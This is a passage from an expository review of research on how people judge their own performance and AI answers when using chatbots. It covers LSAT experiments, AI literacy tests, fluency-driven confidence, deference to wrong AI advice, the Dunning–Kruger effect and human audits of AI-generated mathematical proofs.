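| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Actual score out of 20 | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated score | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.52 | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Mean AUC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In Study 1, participants' average estimate of their score was higher than the top actual score of 16, which 22 of them reached. Participants' confidence also only weakly indicated which answers were right. It averaged 82 on the slider for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones, and for 36 people it distinguished between the two no better than chance.

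GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly more than the people who were using it. As with Carla and Dev, the totals have two possible explanations. Participants may have accepted nearly every answer, or they may have fixed some errors and changed about as many right answers to wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results give neither an error-catching rate nor a false-rejection rate. When participants described how they used the AI, 59% reported relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Although 55% scored above ChatGPT's average, this is poor evidence of skill, because anyone who copied all the answers when ChatGPT happened to get 14 right would also have beaten its average.

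Much of the overestimate may have come from misjudging the AI. Participants thought ChatGPT alone would have solved about 17.7 of the 20 questions, four more than it did. That average is rough because the spread of responses implies that some people entered numbers above 20. Asking people only how confident they are in the final answer doesn't show whether they misjudged the AI, themselves, or both.

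Study 1 compared AI users with the earlier sample of people working alone, so differences between the participants could have affected the result. Study 2 recruited its own comparison group and promised everyone a small bonus for an accurate estimate, though all participants received it in the end. AI raised actual scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5, so people overestimated their performance by about as much with AI as without it.

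In press accounts, Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* made a causal claim in its headline, and PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* suggested that AI assistance may inflate confidence. Study 1 gave some support to this view, but the better comparison in Study 2 did not.

Study 2 also has weaknesses. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited for the group without AI but only five of the 250 in the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly. This could have removed careless people from one group and left them in the other. The slider ratings also complicate the result. If they are read as percentages, the AI group was less overconfident (by roughly 18 points) than the group without AI (roughly 27). But participants were never asked for a probability, and someone who set the slider at 80 may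 not have expected to be right 80% of the time.

The study's best-known finding is that, among participants who had AI, those who reported more technical understanding of it overestimated their scores slightly more. They reported this in an AI literacy questionnaire that also covered their critical appraisal of AI and their practical skill with it. The correlation was 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation between people. In Study 1, someone one standard deviation above average in reported understanding would be expected to overestimate by about 0.8 of a question more than the average participant. Reported understanding had no reliable relation to AUC in Study 1, but in Study 2 the correlation was −0.21.

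Fernandes and colleagues warned that these correlations were small, but the university's press release gave no figures and quoted one of the researchers, Robin Welsch, saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Renstrom (2026), in an article for the radio station WBUR, wrote about people who "possess greater technical knowledge", but the questionnaire measured only what people said they knew. People who rate themselves generously on one question may do the same on the next, which would produce a correlation even if AI knowledge made no one overconfident.

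### After a perfect LSAT score

GPT-4o got about 68% of these questions right, and AI has since become much better at the test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the full April 2025 LSAT, which became public after their training data ended. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly, DeepSeek-R1 did so with two of the three prompts, and GPT-5 missed one question. Two small models got only 53% and 56% right, so accuracy depends on which model people use.

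GPT-5 got 99.1% of the logical reasoning questions right on ten older LSATs. If someone repeated Study 1 with GPT-5, a participant who copied every answer would have about an 83% chance of getting all 20 right. If she did, but estimated 17, much as people did with GPT-4o, she would underestimate her score by three points. Her AUC would be undefined, because she would have no wrong answers to compare with her right ones.

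The size of the overestimate therefore does not generalize to better AI, and people using better AI may even underestimate themselves. People do underestimate themselves on some tests. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, participants without AI scored 0.93 points higher than they had predicted, out of a possible six.

The weak link between confidence and correctness could well hold for current models too. It was about the same with and without AI, so it may have more to do with how people judge hard reasoning problems than with GPT-4o. Testing this would require problems that current models still get wrong, or stored answers with known errors.

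### Questionnaires and knowledge tests

Experiments like these take participants most of an hour, so many researchers use questionnaires instead. A prominent one is the Collaborative AI Metacognition Scale, by Sidra and Claire Mason of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Mason, Sidra and Reeson argue in *Times Higher Education* that people will need metacognitive skills when they combine their own intelligence with AI. The scale asks people how often they do certain things when they work with AI, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). These include thinking about how to divide the work, checking the goals of the task now and then, and reviewing their own thinking so they don't accept or reject a recommendation too quickly.

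In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, workers answered eleven of the items and then wrote two business briefs each with GPT-5.3. Their answers to the eleven items were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, but people can be consistently wrong about themselves. The study included two of the items, on preparing information for the AI and on reviewing one's judgement, in a model of the quality of the 594 briefs, and neither helped to predict it. This is only weak evidence against the scale, because the briefs had no single right answer and another language model graded them.

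*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar 13-item scale, developed over six studies. All such scales depend on people knowing their own habits, and the study with Raven's matrices gives reason to doubt that they do.

Another drawback of asking how often people check is that checking more often is not always better. *From AI literacy to cognitive AI safety*, a study of AI use in education, found that people with high AI literacy did not check everything, but considered the stakes, the effort, how well they knew the subject and whether they would be held responsible. A user who skips checks that aren't worth the time may be supervising the AI well but would score lower on a frequency scale than someone who checks everything.

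Knowledge tests avoid self-report by asking questions with right and wrong answers. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, which has 20 multiple-choice questions about how generative AI works, how to use it, how to evaluate its output and what ethical problems it raises. The researchers started with 25 questions and dropped five that did not distinguish well between strong and weak students. The final version had an alpha of 0.80 among 355 students. In a separate group of 83, test scores predicted performance on tasks with a chatbot better than students' ratings of their own ChatGPT skills did.

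The test still doesn't measure whether people can judge an answer. In one question, students choose what to do next with an AI summary of a research paper. Comparing it with the original paper is clearly the best option, but students never have to make the comparison or find a mistake. A student who chooses correctly might not bother to check in practice, or might check and miss the error. Some of the knowledge the test covers also dates quickly. Another question uses a summary of the latest financial markets to test whether students know that a model's training data has a cutoff date, but the cutoff matters less when the chatbot can search the web.

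Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*, gave the test to 6,746 new students at two American universities in 2025. The students got 59% right on average. Those planning to study science or engineering scored less than half a point higher, out of 20, than other students at the same university. The students took the test at home, unsupervised, and it didn't affect their grades, so some may not have tried hard and others could have asked a chatbot.

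Staff at one of the universities thought the test neglected metacognition and added three questions about it, such as how students can make sure that AI helps their learning. The answers had an alpha of only 0.56, which is too low to combine them into a single score. Finney and colleagues suggest that metacognition about AI may be a set of separate skills, but alpha could also be low because there were only three questions.

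In the same study, students who said they always relied on AI for academic work scored 6.9 out of 20, far lower than the rest. This group had only 61 students, and some may have clicked through without reading, since random guessing would give about 5. Across the whole sample, AI use and test scores had almost no correlation (−0.04).

### Designing a better test

A better test would ask people to judge actual AI answers that researchers already know to be right or wrong. For the physiotherapist, these could be solutions to 100 problems about patient data. Saved answers work better than a live chatbot, which may give two participants different answers to the same problem. Where possible, the errors should come from real models, because invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than those users encounter.

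Researchers also have to choose how many answers contain errors. Rare errors are realistic but give imprecise results. With 20 errors among 100 answers, Dev's error-catching rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, and his true d′ could plausibly be from 0.6 to 1.9. With 50 errors, the margin would shrink to about 14 points. But people who see many errors will probably become more suspicious than they would be in everyday use. A test could have one part with few errors and another with many, to see whether people adjust their thresholds.

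The problems should cover several levels of difficulty, measured by how often people similar to the participants solve them without help. Each level needs both right and wrong AI answers. If the AI failed only on hard problems, a user could get a fairly high d′ by rejecting the answer to every problem that looked hard, without evaluating any answers. Researchers can prevent this by preparing a right and a wrong answer to each problem and showing each participant one of them at random. They can then calculate d′ separately for easy and hard problems.

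Participants should rate their confidence in the AI's answer before they check it, and their confidence in their own verdict afterwards. If they gave both ratings at the same time, one should follow from the other. Someone who thinks an answer has a 10% chance of being right, and so rejects it, should be 90% confident in that verdict. Asking at different times shows what the check contributed. If the physiotherapist is 90% sure of every answer at first, and then accepts every answer with 90% confidence, whether it is right or wrong, her checking has achieved nothing. The ratings wouldn't explain why, so some participants could also think aloud, one of the methods that Tankelevitch and colleagues recommend for studying metacognition in AI users.

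The test should also let people say that they cannot tell. Otherwise researchers could not distinguish someone who sensibly suspends judgement from someone who guesses. When someone says she cannot tell, researchers could still ask for her best guess. They could then calculate d′ for every problem and see whether she suspends judgement on the problems where her guesses are worst.

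## Why AI answers raise people's confidence

People infer whether they are right from cues, such as how quickly an answer came to mind or how familiar a problem looks, because they cannot observe it directly. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, set out this theory for people learning pairs of words. Intrinsic cues belong to the material, such as how hard a pair looks. Extrinsic cues come from the conditions of study, such as how often a pair appears. Mnemonic cues come from the learner's own experience, such as how easily the second word comes back. In four experiments, difficulty affected learners' predictions of their recall about as much as it affected their actual recall, but they underestimated how much repetition and longer viewing would help.

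Ackerman and Thompson (2017) applied the same idea to problem-solving in *Meta-Reasoning*. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Researchers study such first answers by asking people to answer immediately and rate how right the answer feels, then letting them reconsider. People who feel strongly that they are right spend little time rethinking and seldom change their answer. Answers that come to mind quickly tend to feel right whether or not they are.

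Relying on these cues can be reasonable. Koriat (2008) found that people remember easily learned items better, so ease of learning is a fair guide to later memory. If the physiotherapist recognises a common knee injury at once, she is probably right, because years of practice made her fast. But as Ackerman points out in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*, confidence is only as accurate as the cues behind it. Ease is a poor guide when it comes from something other than the person's own knowledge.

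### Mistaking a clear explanation for understanding

Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand everyday mechanisms, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, then lowered their ratings after trying to write step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. They had overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

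One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. The physiotherapist knows what a t-test is for and can read a p-value. She could easily mistake this for understanding why the test suits her data, until a colleague asked her to explain it.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants started with what they already believed, but a chatbot user has just read an explanation, which probably makes the illusion of understanding worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that learners are especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know anything they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

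### From a fluent answer to a confident user

The chatbot's reply to the physiotherapist has nearly all of these cues. It arrives within seconds, so she never struggles with the problem herself. People are usually less confident in answers that took them longer, according to *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*. A long struggle would have been a sign to her that the problem was hard.

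The reply is also easy to read, although the statistics behind it are difficult, and it uses terms she has seen in many papers, such as "t-test". She can follow the explanation, which moves coherently from the test to the calculation, the p-value and the conclusion. A reply recommending the correct paired test would have read just as smoothly, so none of these cues helps her tell the two apart.

The conversational style may add to the effect. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind human-like language, much as people see faces in clouds. A person who explains t-tests fluently has usually studied them, so readers may assume that a fluent chatbot knows the subject too.

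This account goes further than most of the evidence for it. The theory is mainly about how easily people produce their own answers, which is how *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* defines "answer fluency". Ackerman and Thompson do cite one closer experiment as evidence that speed itself affects confidence. In it, people judged proposed solutions to anagrams after different delays. But *The Impact of Item Difficulty on Judgment of Confidence* describes a study in which fluency raised confidence on easy items but not on difficult ones. That would weaken the theory for difficult problems, which matter most here, unless a clear reply makes a hard problem seem easy. Experiments with real AI answers test the idea more directly.

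### What models' probabilities show and what users believe

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) compared users' confidence in AI answers with the models' own. The researchers estimated a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words it might produce next. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 assigned to its chosen letter. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

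The 301 participants did not see these figures. Each read 40 multiple-choice questions and the model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The questions were difficult for them, since people without specialist knowledge get only about 35% of similar questions right.

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60, so the text conveyed little of the information in the probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

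People were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. With GPT-3.5, their confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, and those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did no better. The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overconfidence, because the researchers included many on which the models had low confidence. As a result, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% right, probably less than participants had reason to expect. The choice of questions would not explain the low AUC, which does not depend on calibration.

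In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. Long ones had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while some replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were most confident after long explanations and least confident when there was none. But long explanations didn't help them spot errors (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Participants were less confident when a reply began with "I am not sure", which suggests that better wording could help.

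These models are old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. But *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a research survey, still treats the gap between models' knowledge and users' beliefs as a problem to solve. It also cites evidence that models produce some false answers with high certainty, so showing users a model's confidence would not expose every error.

### Giving up "I don't know"

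A confident user has less reason to suspend judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong.

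In Study 1a the model answered live, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later studies used three recorded answers per question and showed one at random. For example, one question asked which animal was on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. The recorded answers were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, but the correct answer was a sea monster or a griffin. Participants chose whether to see the advice in the first four experiments, but Study 4 displayed it automatically.

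Studies 2 to 4 also paid some participants for accuracy. The table gives shares of all six questions.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | Suspended, without AI | Suspended, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
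| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Study 2 asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Among unpaid participants, the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, although the AI group got only 10% of the questions right. Some of the low ratings in the group without AI were presumably for "I don't know" answers, but even if all of those ratings had been zero, the rest would have averaged only about 36.

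The AI groups got far fewer questions right, so the advice must have led some people to abandon correct answers that they would have given on their own. Many seem to have simply copied the advice. Two of the 18 recorded answers, a white football kit and a green turtle, matched answers that the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who copied every answer could expect to get about 11% right. Unpaid participants with AI got between 7% and 11% right.

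Payment helped a little. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgement, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 3, where each question came with a reminder of this rule, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, and unpaid participants on 5.3. The paid participants also got more questions right, but still suspended judgement on only 8%. On these averages, a paid participant would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase suspension less when AI was available, but none of the three experiments supported this. Larger penalties might have had more effect.

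All five experiments used the same six questions, which the researchers chose because online text was unlikely to contain the answers, and a model that they chose because it got them wrong. When they tried the questions on stronger models in July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an acceptable answer to five of the six, by the researchers' answer key, and there was only one question that every model got wrong. The experiments therefore show how people respond to an AI when they don't know it is nearly always wrong, but not how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use.

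### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments in which 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Most participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which users hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it.

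In Study 1, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI got 46% right. Those with AI got 71% right when it was programmed to be correct and 32% when it was programmed to be wrong. The scores with AI include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. They consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, where 0 would mean they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

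Average confidence was 65% without AI and 77% with it, and it did not reliably fall among people who had received more wrong answers from the AI. Access to AI also improved overall accuracy from 46% to about 51%, even though the AI was wrong about half the time. Confidence rose more than twice as much as accuracy, so people became more overconfident.

In Study 2, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They got fewer puzzles right, whether the AI was right or wrong, but there was no clear evidence that the time limit made them worse at choosing which AI answers to follow.

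Study 3 paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and only 8% of its right answers, compared with 12%. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the control group, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Payment and feedback came together, so the experiment cannot show which helped. Even with both, people followed most of the AI's wrong answers. Across Study 3, people were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

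"Surrender" is a stronger word than the evidence supports. When people consulted an AI that was wrong, Shaw and Nave classified 73% of cases as surrender, but they inferred this from the final answers and did not observe how much thinking people had done. The AI's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents before the chatbot gave the same answer would count as having surrendered.

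### When deferring is sensible

If an AI is right more often than its user, and the user cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, accepting every answer gives the best results. Many people rely on accountants in the same way, filing the tax return they are given without checking the law. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational.

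Steyvers and colleagues' results support this view. On the multiple-choice questions, people gave the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. The AI was right on about half of all the questions, so people tended to reject its weaker answers, but they didn't know enough to replace them with better ones. Suspending judgement might have been wiser, though the experiment did not offer that option.

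High confidence can also be reasonable. In the LSAT experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, AI raised people's scores about as much as it raised their estimates of those scores. Confidence may have been reasonable in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues as well, although they argue that their results cannot reflect sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. Participants received no feedback and did not know which model they were using. If they expected it to be right three-quarters of the time, as many chatbots might be, they had good reason to answer, even under the payment rule. With GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, which got five of the six questions right, an average confidence of 76 would have been slightly too low.

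The effect of payment is some evidence that people do not simply defer to AI. Payment did not change the AI's advice, but paid participants with AI gave more correct answers than unpaid ones, so at least some people could do better than copying the advice. However, unpaid participants had little reason to make an effort, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether paid participants looked up answers elsewhere.

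Longer explanations raise people's confidence, which is harder to explain as sensible deference to a reliable source. Steyvers and colleagues had the same models explain the same answers at different lengths, so beliefs about a model's reliability could not account for the difference in confidence. Length may be a useful cue among people, if those who know more can explain more, but a chatbot can write a long explanation of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one.

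### Telling deference from poor monitoring

Researchers could test whether people are deferring sensibly or relying on fluency by varying the AI's accuracy and telling participants how accurate it is. People who defer sensibly should follow an AI that is right 95% of the time more often than one that is right 60% of the time, and be more confident in its answers. People who rely on fluency would be about equally confident in both.

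They could also ask for each person's answer and confidence before showing the AI's answer, which none of these three studies did. Suppose someone is 90% sure of her answer and thinks the AI is right 75% of the time. If the AI disagrees and she switches to its answer without any other evidence, she is deferring more than her own beliefs justify. Giving an answer first might make people think harder than usual, so the experiment would also need a group that sees the AI's answer immediately.

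Varying the penalty for errors would help to distinguish poor monitoring from poor control. If a right answer gains G and a wrong one loses L, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above L/(G + L). When the gain and loss are both 10 cents, the threshold is 50%. If the loss rises to 40 cents, the threshold rises to 80%, so someone who is 76% sure should no longer answer. If she withholds her answer, her control is working, but her monitoring is still poor if most of the answers she is 76% sure of are wrong. If she is still 76% sure and answers anyway, her control has failed.

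## Why checking fails most on the hardest problems

A user who paid no attention to fluent wording would still need something to judge an AI answer by, and on a hard problem she may not have it. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave the best-known version of this argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- Judging whether an answer is right takes the same knowledge as producing a right answer.
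- People who do badly in a subject lack that knowledge.
- People choose the answer that seems best to them, so unless they notice a mistake, they assume they did well.
- Therefore, people who do badly in a subject are poor at recognising mistakes, whether their own or anyone else's, and overestimate themselves.

For example, someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and, for the same reason, see nothing wrong with the sentence.

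If the argument always held, nobody could supervise an AI in a difficult domain. The physiotherapist who can't choose the right t-test couldn't tell whether the chatbot had chosen well, and wouldn't realize that she couldn't tell.

### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell students tests of humour, grammar and logic. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. Two of the experiments also tested how well people could mark answers, which is closer to what an AI user does.

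In one of these, 17 students from the bottom quarter of a grammar test and 19 from the top quarter each graded five other students' tests. The weaker students' grades correlated with the true scores at 0.37 on average, compared with 0.66 for the stronger students. The weaker students were off by about 3.5 questions per 20-question test, and the stronger ones by about 1.8. Lack of knowledge made people worse at judging others' answers, but their grades still partly tracked the true scores. The weaker students also did not lower their opinion of themselves after seeing better work than their own.

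In the other experiment, 140 students solved ten logic puzzles. Those in the bottom quarter got an average of 0.3 right but thought they had got 5.5 right. Half of the students then read a short training packet on solving such puzzles, and everyone marked their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had the training judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who didn't.

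This is good evidence that knowledge improves monitoring, though the packet taught the method for these same puzzles, and few hard subjects can be taught in ten minutes. The score of 3.5 mostly measures overconfidence a second time, because someone who got nearly every puzzle wrong will misjudge about as many answers as she believes she got right.

### Is it a statistical artefact?

Critics have argued that the pattern could arise even if weak and strong performers had equal insight. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, people in the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by more than 50 points on average, and those in the top quarter would underestimate themselves by more than 20. That is close to what Kruger and Dunning found. Luck adds to the effect, because some of the lowest scorers had a bad day that their self-ratings don't reflect.

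Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, used methods meant to avoid these problems. They compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with their measured intelligence, and found that people misjudged themselves about equally at every level. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this result probably comes from how they recoded the self-ratings. Either way, estimating one's own intelligence is a different task from judging whether a particular answer is correct.

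In a large replication, *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) gave Kruger and Dunning's grammar questions to 3,515 people and their logic questions to 3,543, whom Fernandes and colleagues later compared with their ChatGPT users. Jansen and colleagues then tried to explain participants' estimates of their scores with two mathematical models. In both models, people start with a belief about their ability and revise it according to how many questions they think they got right. That alone makes low scorers overestimate their scores and high scorers underestimate theirs.

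One model assumes that everybody has the same chance of misjudging whether one of their own answers is right, and the other lets that chance fall as scores rise. The second model fitted better on both tests. In its best version for the logic test, the chance was 50% for someone with a score of zero, the same as guessing, and 35% for someone with a perfect score.

The large samples gave strong statistical evidence for the second model, but that model reduced the prediction error by less than 2%. Jansen and colleagues also inferred those percentages from people's estimates of their total scores, without asking about individual answers. Their results support a modest version of Kruger and Dunning's claim. People who know less are somewhat worse at spotting errors, and on hard logic problems even the best reasoners aren't very good at it.

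### The hard-easy effect

Overconfidence also seems to depend on how hard the questions are. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, describe a 1977 finding by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff that people answering general knowledge questions were overconfident on sets where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

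Juslin and colleagues think that most of the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, comes from how researchers measure confidence. When a question has two options, the confidence scale runs from 50% to 100%, so someone who gets half the questions right cannot look underconfident, and someone who gets them all right cannot look overconfident. Researchers also use accuracy twice, once to decide how hard the questions are and again to calculate overconfidence. An unlucky run of answers therefore makes the questions look harder and the person look more overconfident. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for both problems in a review of earlier studies, the effect almost disappeared.

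In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) proved that even perfectly calibrated people will show the hard-easy effect in almost any realistic experiment. For example, someone who has a 75% chance of getting each question right, and always reports 75% confidence, might get 12 right on a 20-question test and look overconfident by 15 points. On another test she might get 18 right and look underconfident by 15 points, although neither her judgement nor the difficulty of the questions has changed.

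The effect is therefore weak evidence of how people form their confidence, but anyone whose confidence doesn't fall as questions get harder will still be overconfident about the hard ones.

Kruger and Dunning point out that people recognise their limits when they have no idea where to start. Few people, for example, think they can translate Slovenian proverbs. A chatbot may weaken this safeguard, because it can give a plausible translation to someone who would never have attempted one.

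### When checking is easier than solving

Kruger and Dunning accept that judging does not always take the same skill as doing. Many basketball coaches cannot dunk, and art appraisers can evaluate calligraphy they could not produce. They thought their argument applied best to subjects such as grammar and logic, where knowing the rules is most of the skill. But even a purely intellectual problem can be much easier to check than to solve.

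Suppose the problem is to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to make 8,051. Someone who tries each prime number in turn will need 23 divisions to find one that works. If an AI suggests 83 × 97, a single multiplication shows that it is right, and the user needs no idea how the AI found it. Other kinds of answer leave more to the user:

| AI answer | Outside check | What the user must still judge |
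|---|---|---|
| A factorisation | Multiply the factors | Whether they are the kind of factors she needs, such as primes |
| A program with good tests | Run the tests | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
| A cited fact | Read the source | Whether the source is reliable and applies to her case |
| An informal proof | Ask an expert to read it | Whether each step follows, or whether to trust the expert |
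| A research design | Very little, even after the study | Whether the study can answer her question |

If the physiotherapist asks for a program that averages her patients' gains, she can try it on three patients whose gains she has worked out by hand. The program could pass this test and still treat a missed appointment as a knee that bends zero degrees. She knows patients miss appointments, so she could think to test for this even if she can't program. But if she has the AI write the tests too, both the program and the tests may leave out this case.

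Checking a cited fact takes a different kind of judgement. If the chatbot cites a paper as evidence that five degrees is a worthwhile gain, she can find the sentence in the paper within minutes. She must then decide whether the patients in the paper were similar enough to her own, which she is well qualified to do.

Her research design is harder to check. Even with the correct paired t-test and its p-value of 0.005, she can't conclude that the exercises caused the improvement, because injured knees often get better with time and she had no comparison group. She could recalculate the p-value, test the program and look up the paired t-test, and all three checks would reassure her. To find the flaw, she has to ask what else could have caused the improvement, which takes much of the knowledge needed to design a study. Kruger and Dunning's argument therefore applies almost fully here.

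Supervision is therefore hardest when a problem is difficult to check, and many problems that are difficult to solve are not.

### How experts check AI proofs

Mathematicians are unusually well equipped to check AI answers, but informal proofs give them trouble too. Kontorovich (2025) argues in *The Shape of Math To Come* that checking a research paper may not be much easier than writing it. In his own field, analytic number theory, one wrong minus sign can ruin an argument that runs for scores of pages. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is about 0.004%.

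*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) is a growing collection of research-level problems whose writers also grade the models' proofs. The best model tested, GPT-5.4, fully solved an estimated 49% of the problems. When models went wrong, they often made a single mistake and stated it confidently, for example by claiming that a "well-known result" implied a key step. They almost never reported being stuck. Different models sometimes used the same false shortcut, so a user who asked a second model could have become more confident in a wrong proof.

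Experts also disagreed when scoring the same answer. In a small test, mathematicians grading from 0 to 3 gave identical scores 56% of the time and scores within one point of each other 90% of the time. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier to spot.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model produced the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then put the results into Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reviews of individual chapters, as they stood on 27 August, and found no confirmed serious error in any main result. But the reviews varied in depth, and three of the ten chapters had only one. Sienicki and Sienicki had also organised the project and contributed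 to the reviews, so they were partly assessing their own work.

One mistaken objection came from a review of Chapter 6, on quantum information, which concluded that a condition in the proof had confused success with failure. In the manuscript, a bar over a symbol showed that the formula referred to failure, but software had lost the bar while extracting text from the PDF. The reviewers' mathematics was sound but applied to a formula that was not in the proof, and the revised audit withdrew the objection. The reviewers knew the subject and could have avoided this false rejection by looking at the original page.

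The reviews of Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture in geometry, left more questions open. One recommended minor revisions, and the other recommended major ones because several passages were too compressed for a reader to verify independently. Neither review reported a confirmed error, so Sienicki and Sienicki suspend judgement and classify the chapter as "verification incomplete". Lean has checked the formal version of the theorem. The remaining work is to fill in the written argument so that people can follow it, and to make sure that the written and formal versions state the same thing.

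The audit can't show how often reviewers catch errors, because nobody planted errors for them to find. A reviewer who missed something important could have written as favourable a report as one who checked every line. Chapter 7 later received a separate kind of support when another researcher announced a stronger theorem, which implies OpenAI's result as long as the two use the same definitions and assumptions.

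### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, regardless of how persuasive the proof is or who wrote it. Users can rely on Lean to check that the proof establishes the formal statement, but they still have to judge whether that statement is the one they meant.

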